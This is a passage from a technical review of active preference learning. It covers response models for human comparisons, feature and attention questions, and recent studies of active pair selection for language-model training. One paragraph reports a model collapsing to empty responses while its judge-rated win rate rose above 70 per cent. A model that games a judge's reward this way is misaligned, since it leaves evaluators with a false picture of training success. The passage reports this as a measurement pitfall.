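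This idea could reduce the incentive to show extreme behaviour. In the earlier example of a trade-off between collision avoidance and lane keeping, making both options worse raised the information gain under the logistic model from 0.16 bits to 0.999. If people's errors instead grow in proportion to the points they mind losing, the same formula with σ₀ = 0.3 gives 89 per cent reliability and about 0.51 bits at every level of severity. A query showing a near miss would then be as informative as one showing a crash, so the learner would gain nothing by choosing the crash, but it would still need another way to keep its queries realistic.

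The published tests don't establish that people actually behave this way:

- On artificial data, the method learned more accurately than a query-synthesis method designed for a different response model, and its advantage was clear only at the higher noise level. The paper acknowledges that this was an imperfect comparison.
- A test with text summaries used the stored choices of three people in an existing dataset. It compared ways of choosing pairs under the new model, and the fast approximations did about as well as a search over the whole pool. It didn't test whether the new model predicted these people's choices better than the logistic one.
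- For tuning a simulated robot's controller, a program gave the answers and became more reliable as the gap in tracking error grew. It therefore behaved like the standard model, in which no pair is too far apart.

Evidence from people in other studies is mixed. In the S-EPOA and CLARIFY experiments, labellers were more accurate when the difference in return was larger, but they were applying fixed criteria to similar kinds of movement. The two people in the study by Kazantzidis and colleagues also agreed more about unsafe driving than about ordinary driving, but they had only one simple rule to apply. Choosing between two different kinds of failure requires a trade-off, and none of these experiments tested how reliably people make that trade-off as both failures become more severe.

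### Asking which feature mattered

People may find comparisons easier if the options differ in only a few ways. Basu and colleagues found some evidence of this in 2018 while testing a method in which people say which of two trajectories they prefer and which feature was most responsible for their preference.

Their model gives the probability that a person names feature i as

P(i) = exp(β w_i |Φ_i(A) − Φ_i(B)|) / Σ_j exp(β w_j |Φ_j(A) − Φ_j(B)|)

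The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. A person will probably name a feature that matters a lot to them and differs a lot between the two trajectories.

A feature question can provide information even when the comparison provides almost none. In the earlier pair, one car is both faster (by 3) and farther from the other vehicle (by 4). The hurried person (0.8, 0.2) and the cautious person (0.3, 0.7) will both almost certainly prefer that car, but with β = 1, the hurried person would name speed with probability 0.83 and the cautious person with probability 0.13. If the two types are equally likely, the feature question provides 0.39 bits, as much as the useful comparison between A and B.

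The learner assumes that the answers to the two questions are independent given the person's weights. This simplifies the calculation, but a person who misreads a clip may get both answers wrong for the same reason. People can also answer "I don't know" to the feature question, and the learner then uses only the comparison. The researchers predict this response when all the features are about equally likely.

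A small pilot study estimated how reliably people answered the comparisons. The reliability coefficient β was 1.6 when people answered only comparisons and 5.65 when they also answered feature questions. If two options differ in reward by 0.5, these values correspond to choosing the better option 69 and 94 per cent of the time.

This difference has two possible explanations. Thinking about the features may have helped people compare the trajectories, as most participants thought it did. But the method with feature questions also chose pairs that differed in very few features, which may have made the comparisons easier. To separate these effects, researchers would have to show everyone the same pairs and ask only some people the feature questions.

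In simulation, the full method learned faster than using comparisons alone, whether or not the simulated people made mistakes. In a later user study on driving style, participants preferred the car trained with feature questions and reported a better experience teaching it.

### Directing people's attention

People can also give misleading answers because they overlook something in a clip. To address this, Merker and colleagues' system can display a message before each question, explaining that the learner is unsure about the features the person neglected in their demonstrations and asking the person to focus on them.

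Their response model gives each feature its own reliability coefficient:

P(A) = exp(Σ β_i w_i Φ_i(A)) / (exp(Σ β_i w_i Φ_i(A)) + exp(Σ β_i w_i Φ_i(B)))

If the learner gives no explanation, every β_i has the same positive value. If it asks the person to focus on certain features, it sets β_i to zero for all other features, assuming the person will ignore them completely.

The researchers tested explanations that told people what to look at and a corrected starting belief that led to better-chosen questions. Twelve people tried all four combinations, with and without each change, and answered ten questions for each of two tasks per combination. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and reduced mental workload (p = 0.002), while the corrected starting belief had no measurable effect on workload (p = 0.985).

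The study made this easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers told participants which objectives the robot should follow and the learner knew exactly which features the demonstrations had neglected. Participants didn't significantly prefer the explanations when they ranked the four combinations (p = 0.231). One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features personally.

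Asking people to focus on one feature can also hide how much it matters compared with the others. Suppose the learner asks the person choosing between A and B to consider only distance to the other vehicle. With β = 1, the hurried person picks B, the more distant option, with probability 0.69, and the cautious person does so with probability 0.94. The expected information gain falls from 0.39 bits to 0.08 because both people like more distance and no longer have to trade it against speed.

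Merker and colleagues saw a related problem in simulation. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first, but performance declined as the learner kept asking about that feature. Its estimated weight kept growing, which forced the other weights to shrink because the weight vector had a limited length. They suggest that the learner should broaden the person's attention once it has learned enough about the neglected feature. The user study stopped after ten questions per task, so it can't show when the learner should make that change.

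Another risk is that people won't follow the instruction. Someone told to consider only distance might still choose the faster car because they are in a hurry. The learner would treat this as an answer about distance and could infer that the person likes driving close to other vehicles.

### What happens when the response model is wrong

Information gain can treat a hard question as easy because it estimates difficulty from the response model, and researchers may not have measured how reliably people answer that kind of question.

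In the collision and lane-keeping example, the most extreme query appears to provide 0.999 bits because the logistic model predicts that almost everyone will answer correctly. If people instead found the choice confusing and answered correctly only 70 per cent of the time, the query would provide 0.12 bits, less than the 0.16 bits the model predicts for the mild query. The learner would still choose the extreme query because it uses the predicted value.

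The learner would also give the answer too much weight. One wrong answer to the extreme query would reduce the learner's probability for the correct type from 50 per cent to less than 0.01 per cent. The learner would then need ten more correct answers than wrong ones to the mild query to return to 50 per cent.

Experiments with simulated people who share the learner's response model can't reveal this mistake. The artificial teachers in the S-EPOA and CLARIFY experiments didn't share that model, but they too had trouble only when the returns were close, never because both clips were bizarre. Bıyık and colleagues' 2019 ease ratings came from real people, but they showed only that questions chosen by information gain were easier than those chosen by volume removal, not that information gain estimates difficulty accurately.

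One remedy is to estimate reliability from people's answers, as Basu and colleagues did in their pilot study. But one coefficient per person might not be enough, because someone could be very reliable when comparing ordinary overtaking and unreliable when comparing crashes. The designer could estimate separate coefficients for different kinds of query, or limit how certain any single answer can make the learner.

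### Separating realism from difficulty

Asking the same question twice is a simple way to measure consistency. If someone answers correctly with probability r and their errors are independent, they will give the same answer both times with probability r² + (1 − r)². This is 82 per cent for someone who is right 90 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent for someone who is right 70 per cent of the time. The researcher doesn't need to know the person's true reward. But people may remember their first answer or misunderstand the clip in the same way twice, so consistency can overstate accuracy. The S-EPOA and CLARIFY experiments instead compared answers with a known reward, which works only if the researchers decide in advance what counts as better.

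None of these studies separates the effect of realism from the effect of difficulty. Lang and Baum's blended digits were ambiguous as well as strange, Tung and colleagues changed the environments along with the routes, and Reddy and colleagues used simulated people to provide the labels in their car-racing test.

Stated-choice experiments in economics are useful for separating the two. In these experiments, people choose between hypothetical products or policies, such as a slow, cheap train and a fast, expensive one. Because the researcher writes the options, they can change how plausible the options are while keeping the trade-off the same.

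A driving study could do something similar with two pairs of clips that have the same difference in features. One pair might show two ordinary ways of overtaking, and the other might show cars sliding along the verge. The logistic model would predict the same answers for both pairs. Researchers could ask each question twice, several days apart, and have another group rate how plausible the clips look. If people were less consistent about the sliding cars, that would be evidence that implausible behaviour is harder to judge even when the trade-off is the same.

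## Does active selection help when training language models?

The evidence on language models is mixed. In one study, a selection rule took 20 times as long as random selection and gave no consistent benefit. In another, models trained on selected pairs did better than models trained on six times as many random pairs. The two studies took their candidate texts from very different sources, which probably explains part of the disagreement.

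### How the problem changes with text

*CoAct* (2026), a paper on preference learning with both human and AI labels, traces active selection for language models back to the robotics work of Sadigh and colleagues and of Bıyık and Sadigh. For language models, a query is a prompt, such as a request for travel advice, and two responses to it. The learner needs no simulator or trajectory optimiser, because a language model can write as many candidate responses as the designer wants.

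When the model being trained writes both responses, the query is realistic because it shows what the model would actually answer. Selecting recent behaviour in control tasks has a similar purpose. The learner still has to choose which prompts to use and which responses to compare.

The labeller is often another model, because people are slow and expensive. When a model can label a comparison in a fraction of a second, reducing the number of labels saves little, and selecting the comparisons may take more computing time than it saves.

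### A test in which random pairs did as well

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested active selection with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that needs no separate reward model. DPO makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. The change in likelihood acts as an implicit reward:

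r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the current model answers prompt x with response y, π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the frozen copy, and β is a constant.

The selection rule has two stages:

1. The model writes several responses to each prompt. The learner averages their negative log probabilities, which estimates how uncertain the model is about what to write, and keeps the prompts with the highest averages.
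2. For each of those prompts, the learner picks the pairs of responses with the largest difference in implicit reward.

A judge model then labels the selected pairs, and the language model trains on them.

The second stage is an odd way to look for uncertainty because it favours pairs the model is already confident about. If two responses differ in implicit reward by 4, the model gives the higher-scoring one a 98 per cent chance of winning. DPO makes only a small adjustment if the judge agrees and a large one if the judge disagrees, so the rule should help most when the model is confidently wrong. At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so every difference is zero and the second stage can't rank the pairs.

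Oh and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow instructions. The judges included a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a stronger one (Skywork), one built for safety (Beaver) and three versions of GPT-5. The researchers measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's, and how much accuracy changed on seven standard benchmarks.

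Random pairs led to a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. The table lists six of the 27, chosen to show how much the results varied. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
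| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 55% | 76% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | 93% | 72% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 49% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 81% | 44% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Instructions, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 43% | 62% | −9.4 | −9.5 |

Active selection also took longer, with one cycle of choosing pairs and training on them taking 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. If people had to label each batch by hand, the extra three minutes would matter much less.

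The clearest benefit was in training Gemma-2B to be harmless. With active selection, the model's benchmark accuracy hardly changed, whereas with random pairs it fell by an average of 10 points under the Beaver judge and 12 under DeBERTa. The results for random pairs varied so much between runs that one or two collapsed runs could account for most of the drop.

In one such collapse, Gemma-2B's average response shrank from 206 characters to 4 after 300 steps of training with the Beaver judge, and by step 500 every sampled response was empty. Yet its win rate rose above 70 per cent. Empty responses are harmless, but a judge that picks them as winners is a poor guide to whether training has worked, so the higher win rates in the table don't always mean better models.

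Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection might help prevent collapse in fragile models, but even this benefit was unreliable. On the instruction-following task, Llama-3.2-3B under DeBERTa lost a lot of accuracy on average with active selection and none with random pairs. Under Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B lost about 9 or 10 points with either method.

The study tested only one selection rule, and all its models were small by current standards. Its prompts came from two public datasets, and models did all the labelling. The results are good evidence against using this rule by default, but other rules might do better.

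### Choosing among the answers of 30 models

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared several rules and got much better results with two of them. Their system works in batches of 64 prompts:

1. Thirty models from 12 families, with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters, each respond to every prompt.
2. Twenty small neural networks predict the reward of each response. Their average is the estimate, and the spread of their predictions gives a margin of error.
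3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 responses.
4. A large judge model scores both responses for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The one with the higher average wins.
5. The 20 networks train on the answers so far, and the system moves on to the next batch.

Suppose the networks give response A a reward of 3 ± 0.5, response B 2 ± 2 and response C 0 ± 1. A rule called InfoMax selects the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, which is A and B, because the chance that A wins could be anywhere from 18 to 97 per cent. DeltaUCB, one of the researchers' own rules, selects the pair with the largest plausible gap in reward, which is B and C, because B could be worth as much as 4 and C as little as −1.

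Their other new rule, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), adds randomness. It draws a value for each response from within that response's margin of error and picks the response with the highest value, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest.

The researchers used the selected pairs to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows how much each model improved on benchmarks with a maximum score of 1.

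| Rule | Pair it selects | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two that both look excellent | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst, after the judge scores all 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | One from a large Qwen model and one from a small one | +0.137 | +0.100 |
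| DRTS | One that looks good and one that looks bad | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |

For fine-tuning, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB worked better than 60,000 random ones. The savings were smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset without active selection.

InfoMax, which selects comparisons to reduce uncertainty, did worse than random selection for fine-tuning. Double Thompson sampling compared pairs of excellent responses, which did not help either. Its winners and losers averaged 4.86 and 4.58 on the judge's scale from 1 to 5, while those chosen by DRTS averaged 4.75 and 1.97. Melikidze and colleagues argue that a wide gap in quality gives a clearer training signal.

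DeltaQwen makes this result harder to interpret. It uses no labels and assumes that the larger model's response is better, yet it had the highest score for fine-tuning. Some of the benefit of wide gaps may come from learning to write like a strong model instead of a weak one, which requires little information about anyone's preferences. But DeltaQwen did badly at training reward models, and its fine-tuning results fell sharply with two other training methods in place of DPO, while DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best.

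DRTS and DeltaUCB's advantage in reward modelling is less certain than it appears in the table. When the researchers repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average gains were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 for random selection in the main comparison. The repeats may have used different settings, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The fine-tuning gains held up better, at 0.114 and 0.101.

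Active selection reduces the number of labels needed, but not the amount of computing. Writing 30 responses to every prompt took about 600 GPU hours. The researchers used another 600 to have the judge score all the responses in advance, which let them compare selection rules. A practical system would need scores only for the selected pairs.

### Asking about near-ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend almost the opposite of DeltaUCB. Their learner has to predict the preferred response in every pair in a pool, so it concentrates on the pairs whose winner it doesn't yet know. It scores a pair as

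score = margin of error − |estimated reward gap|

A positive score means that the margin of error includes zero, so either response could still be the better one.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A rule based only on the widest margin of error would select Pair 1, although the learner can already identify the better response. Pair 3 would be selected by a rule based only on the smallest gap. Zhao and Jun's rule selects Pair 2, which has more uncertainty left to remove.

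The paper illustrates the advantage with d unrelated pairs, one with a small reward gap ε and the rest with a gap of 1. A rule based only on the margin of error spreads its questions almost evenly across the pairs, so the number of labels it needs grows in proportion to d/ε². The paper's rule concentrates on the small-gap pair and needs a number proportional to d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

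The paper's main guarantee is for a more elaborate algorithm, which works in rounds and drops each pair once its winner is clear. With high probability, it identifies the better response in every pair. Ignoring logarithmic factors and a fixed constant, the leading term in the number of labels it needs is at most 1/(8p(1 − p)) times a lower bound that applies to any method, where p is the predicted probability that the better response wins in the most one-sided pair. This factor is about 1.2 if the largest reward gap is 2 and about 19 if it is 5.

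The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that no pair is exactly tied, and that repeated answers to the same question have independent errors. People make the most labelling errors when the two options are similar, so finding the better option in a nearly tied pair can take many answers. For a chatbot, that effort may be wasted, because giving the slightly worse response does little harm.

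Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on stored human answers from a public dataset of helpful and harmless responses. They used a small language model, Gemma 2, to turn each response into a list of features and trained only the weights on those features. This frozen-backbone setting matches their theory better than ordinary training, which also changes the features.

Over 50 runs with 50 labels per batch, models trained on pairs chosen by the rule predicted held-out answers more accurately than models trained on pairs chosen at random or by four other methods. One of the four, D-optimal design, picks the pairs that most reduce the total volume of uncertainty about the weights. It did well early on but then improved slowly. Choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated gap did poorly at first but then improved quickly.

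The researchers also used the learned rewards to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two judge models favoured the responses picked with the researchers' method, but some of the differences could have been due to chance. They didn't train a language model on the rewards, and they say it is still an open question how much a better reward model would improve the final system.

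### Why the results differ

The diversity of the candidate responses is probably the most important difference between the two studies. Oh and colleagues compared responses from a single model, and those responses may have been similar in quality. Melikidze and colleagues could compare a response from one of the strongest open models with one from a model a thousandth of its size. When they restricted the pool to the 15 largest models, performance fell substantially. A pool of ten models, the five largest and the five smallest, did about as well as all 30.

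This diversity makes the comparisons somewhat less realistic, since many of the rejected responses came from weak models and may be unlike anything the model in training would write. The results were still good, but a judge model labelled the pairs, and people might find some too easy to be worth their time.

The rule that Oh and colleagues tested and the two successful rules in Melikidze and colleagues' *ActiveUltraFeedback* all select comparisons with wide gaps. But Oh and colleagues measured the gap with the same model they were training, so its mistakes could affect the selection. *ActiveUltraFeedback* used separate networks built on an existing reward model. Its budget doesn't include the labels used to train that reward model, so the method appears to need fewer labels than it would in a specialised field with no good reward model.

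A selection rule can also reduce the wrong uncertainty. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) argues that the key challenge is to find the uncertainties most relevant to improving the model. InfoMax has no way to identify these uncertainties, and it often selected responses from small, erratic models because their quality was hard to predict.

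The label budget could also hide a benefit. Oh and colleagues compared models after a fixed 625 training steps, so the final scores wouldn't show an early advantage for active selection if random selection later caught up. Melikidze and colleagues plotted performance against the number of labels, which let them see that a small selected set could beat a large random one.

Finally, the studies measured success differently. Zhao and Jun mainly tested whether a reward model predicted people's answers, while Oh and colleagues tested the trained language model. The DeltaQwen results show that the same pairs can be excellent for training one kind of model and poor for training the other. Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same rules on both kinds of pool and measuring both outcomes at several budgets.

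The largest reported saving comes from Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their system at Google DeepMind matched ordinary training on 200,000. They extrapolate that a million labels could match ordinary training on a billion. But the tenfold saving can't all be attributed to selection, because the system also updates its models as answers arrive and slightly increases every reward signal.

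### Similar candidates can hide disagreements

No selection rule can pick out a difference that never appears among the candidates. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a response that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes a faith-based response only 2 per cent of the time, a set of four independent samples has about an 8 per cent chance of including both kinds.

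In a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, participants chose among three responses to each prompt written to reflect different values and one default response from a Llama model. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their responses leaned towards secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41 per cent of the participants' preferences.

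Drawing more random samples from the same model is an inefficient way to fix this. On average, only 15 per cent of sets of four ordinary responses included one with traditional values. When the researchers asked a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", the share rose to 60 per cent. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

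In the next experiment, a judge model chose the preferred responses for training models to favour particular values. When the judge chose between ordinary samples, the fine-tuned models did little better than chance against the original model, even if the samples came from 21 different models. When it chose between negatively correlated samples from one model, the fine-tuned models beat the original about 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

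A pool of many models therefore doesn't guarantee a range of values. Selecting for wide gaps in quality between responses wouldn't provide one either. Nearly everyone, whatever their religion, will prefer a clear, accurate response to a garbled one, so their choice reveals little about how people differ.

Zhang and colleagues used the new sampling method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. They didn't compare active with random selection, but the dataset could support such a test because at least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts.

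### Choosing whom to ask

When people provide the labels, the learner can also choose who answers each question. Liu and colleagues describe methods that give each annotator a separate value of β, the reliability coefficient in the response model.

Suppose two responses differ in reward by 1, and the learner assigns equal probability to each being the better one. An annotator with β = 0.5 would pick the better response 62 per cent of the time, so each answer would provide 0.04 bits of information. An annotator with β = 2 would pick it 88 per cent of the time, and each answer would provide 0.47 bits. Even at ten times the price per answer, the second annotator would provide more information for the same money.

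A learner can score every combination of question and annotator and pick the best. A nurse may judge medical advice well and computer code badly, but many methods assume that an annotator is equally reliable on every subject. Liu and colleagues describe a newer method that lets reliability vary by type of prompt and chooses prompts and annotators together.

A reliability coefficient can't distinguish carelessness from disagreement. If most annotators prefer secular responses, someone who consistently prefers religious ones will appear unreliable, and the learner will stop selecting them. Before choosing annotators by reliability, a designer has to decide whether the reward should represent an average person, a particular group or each user separately.
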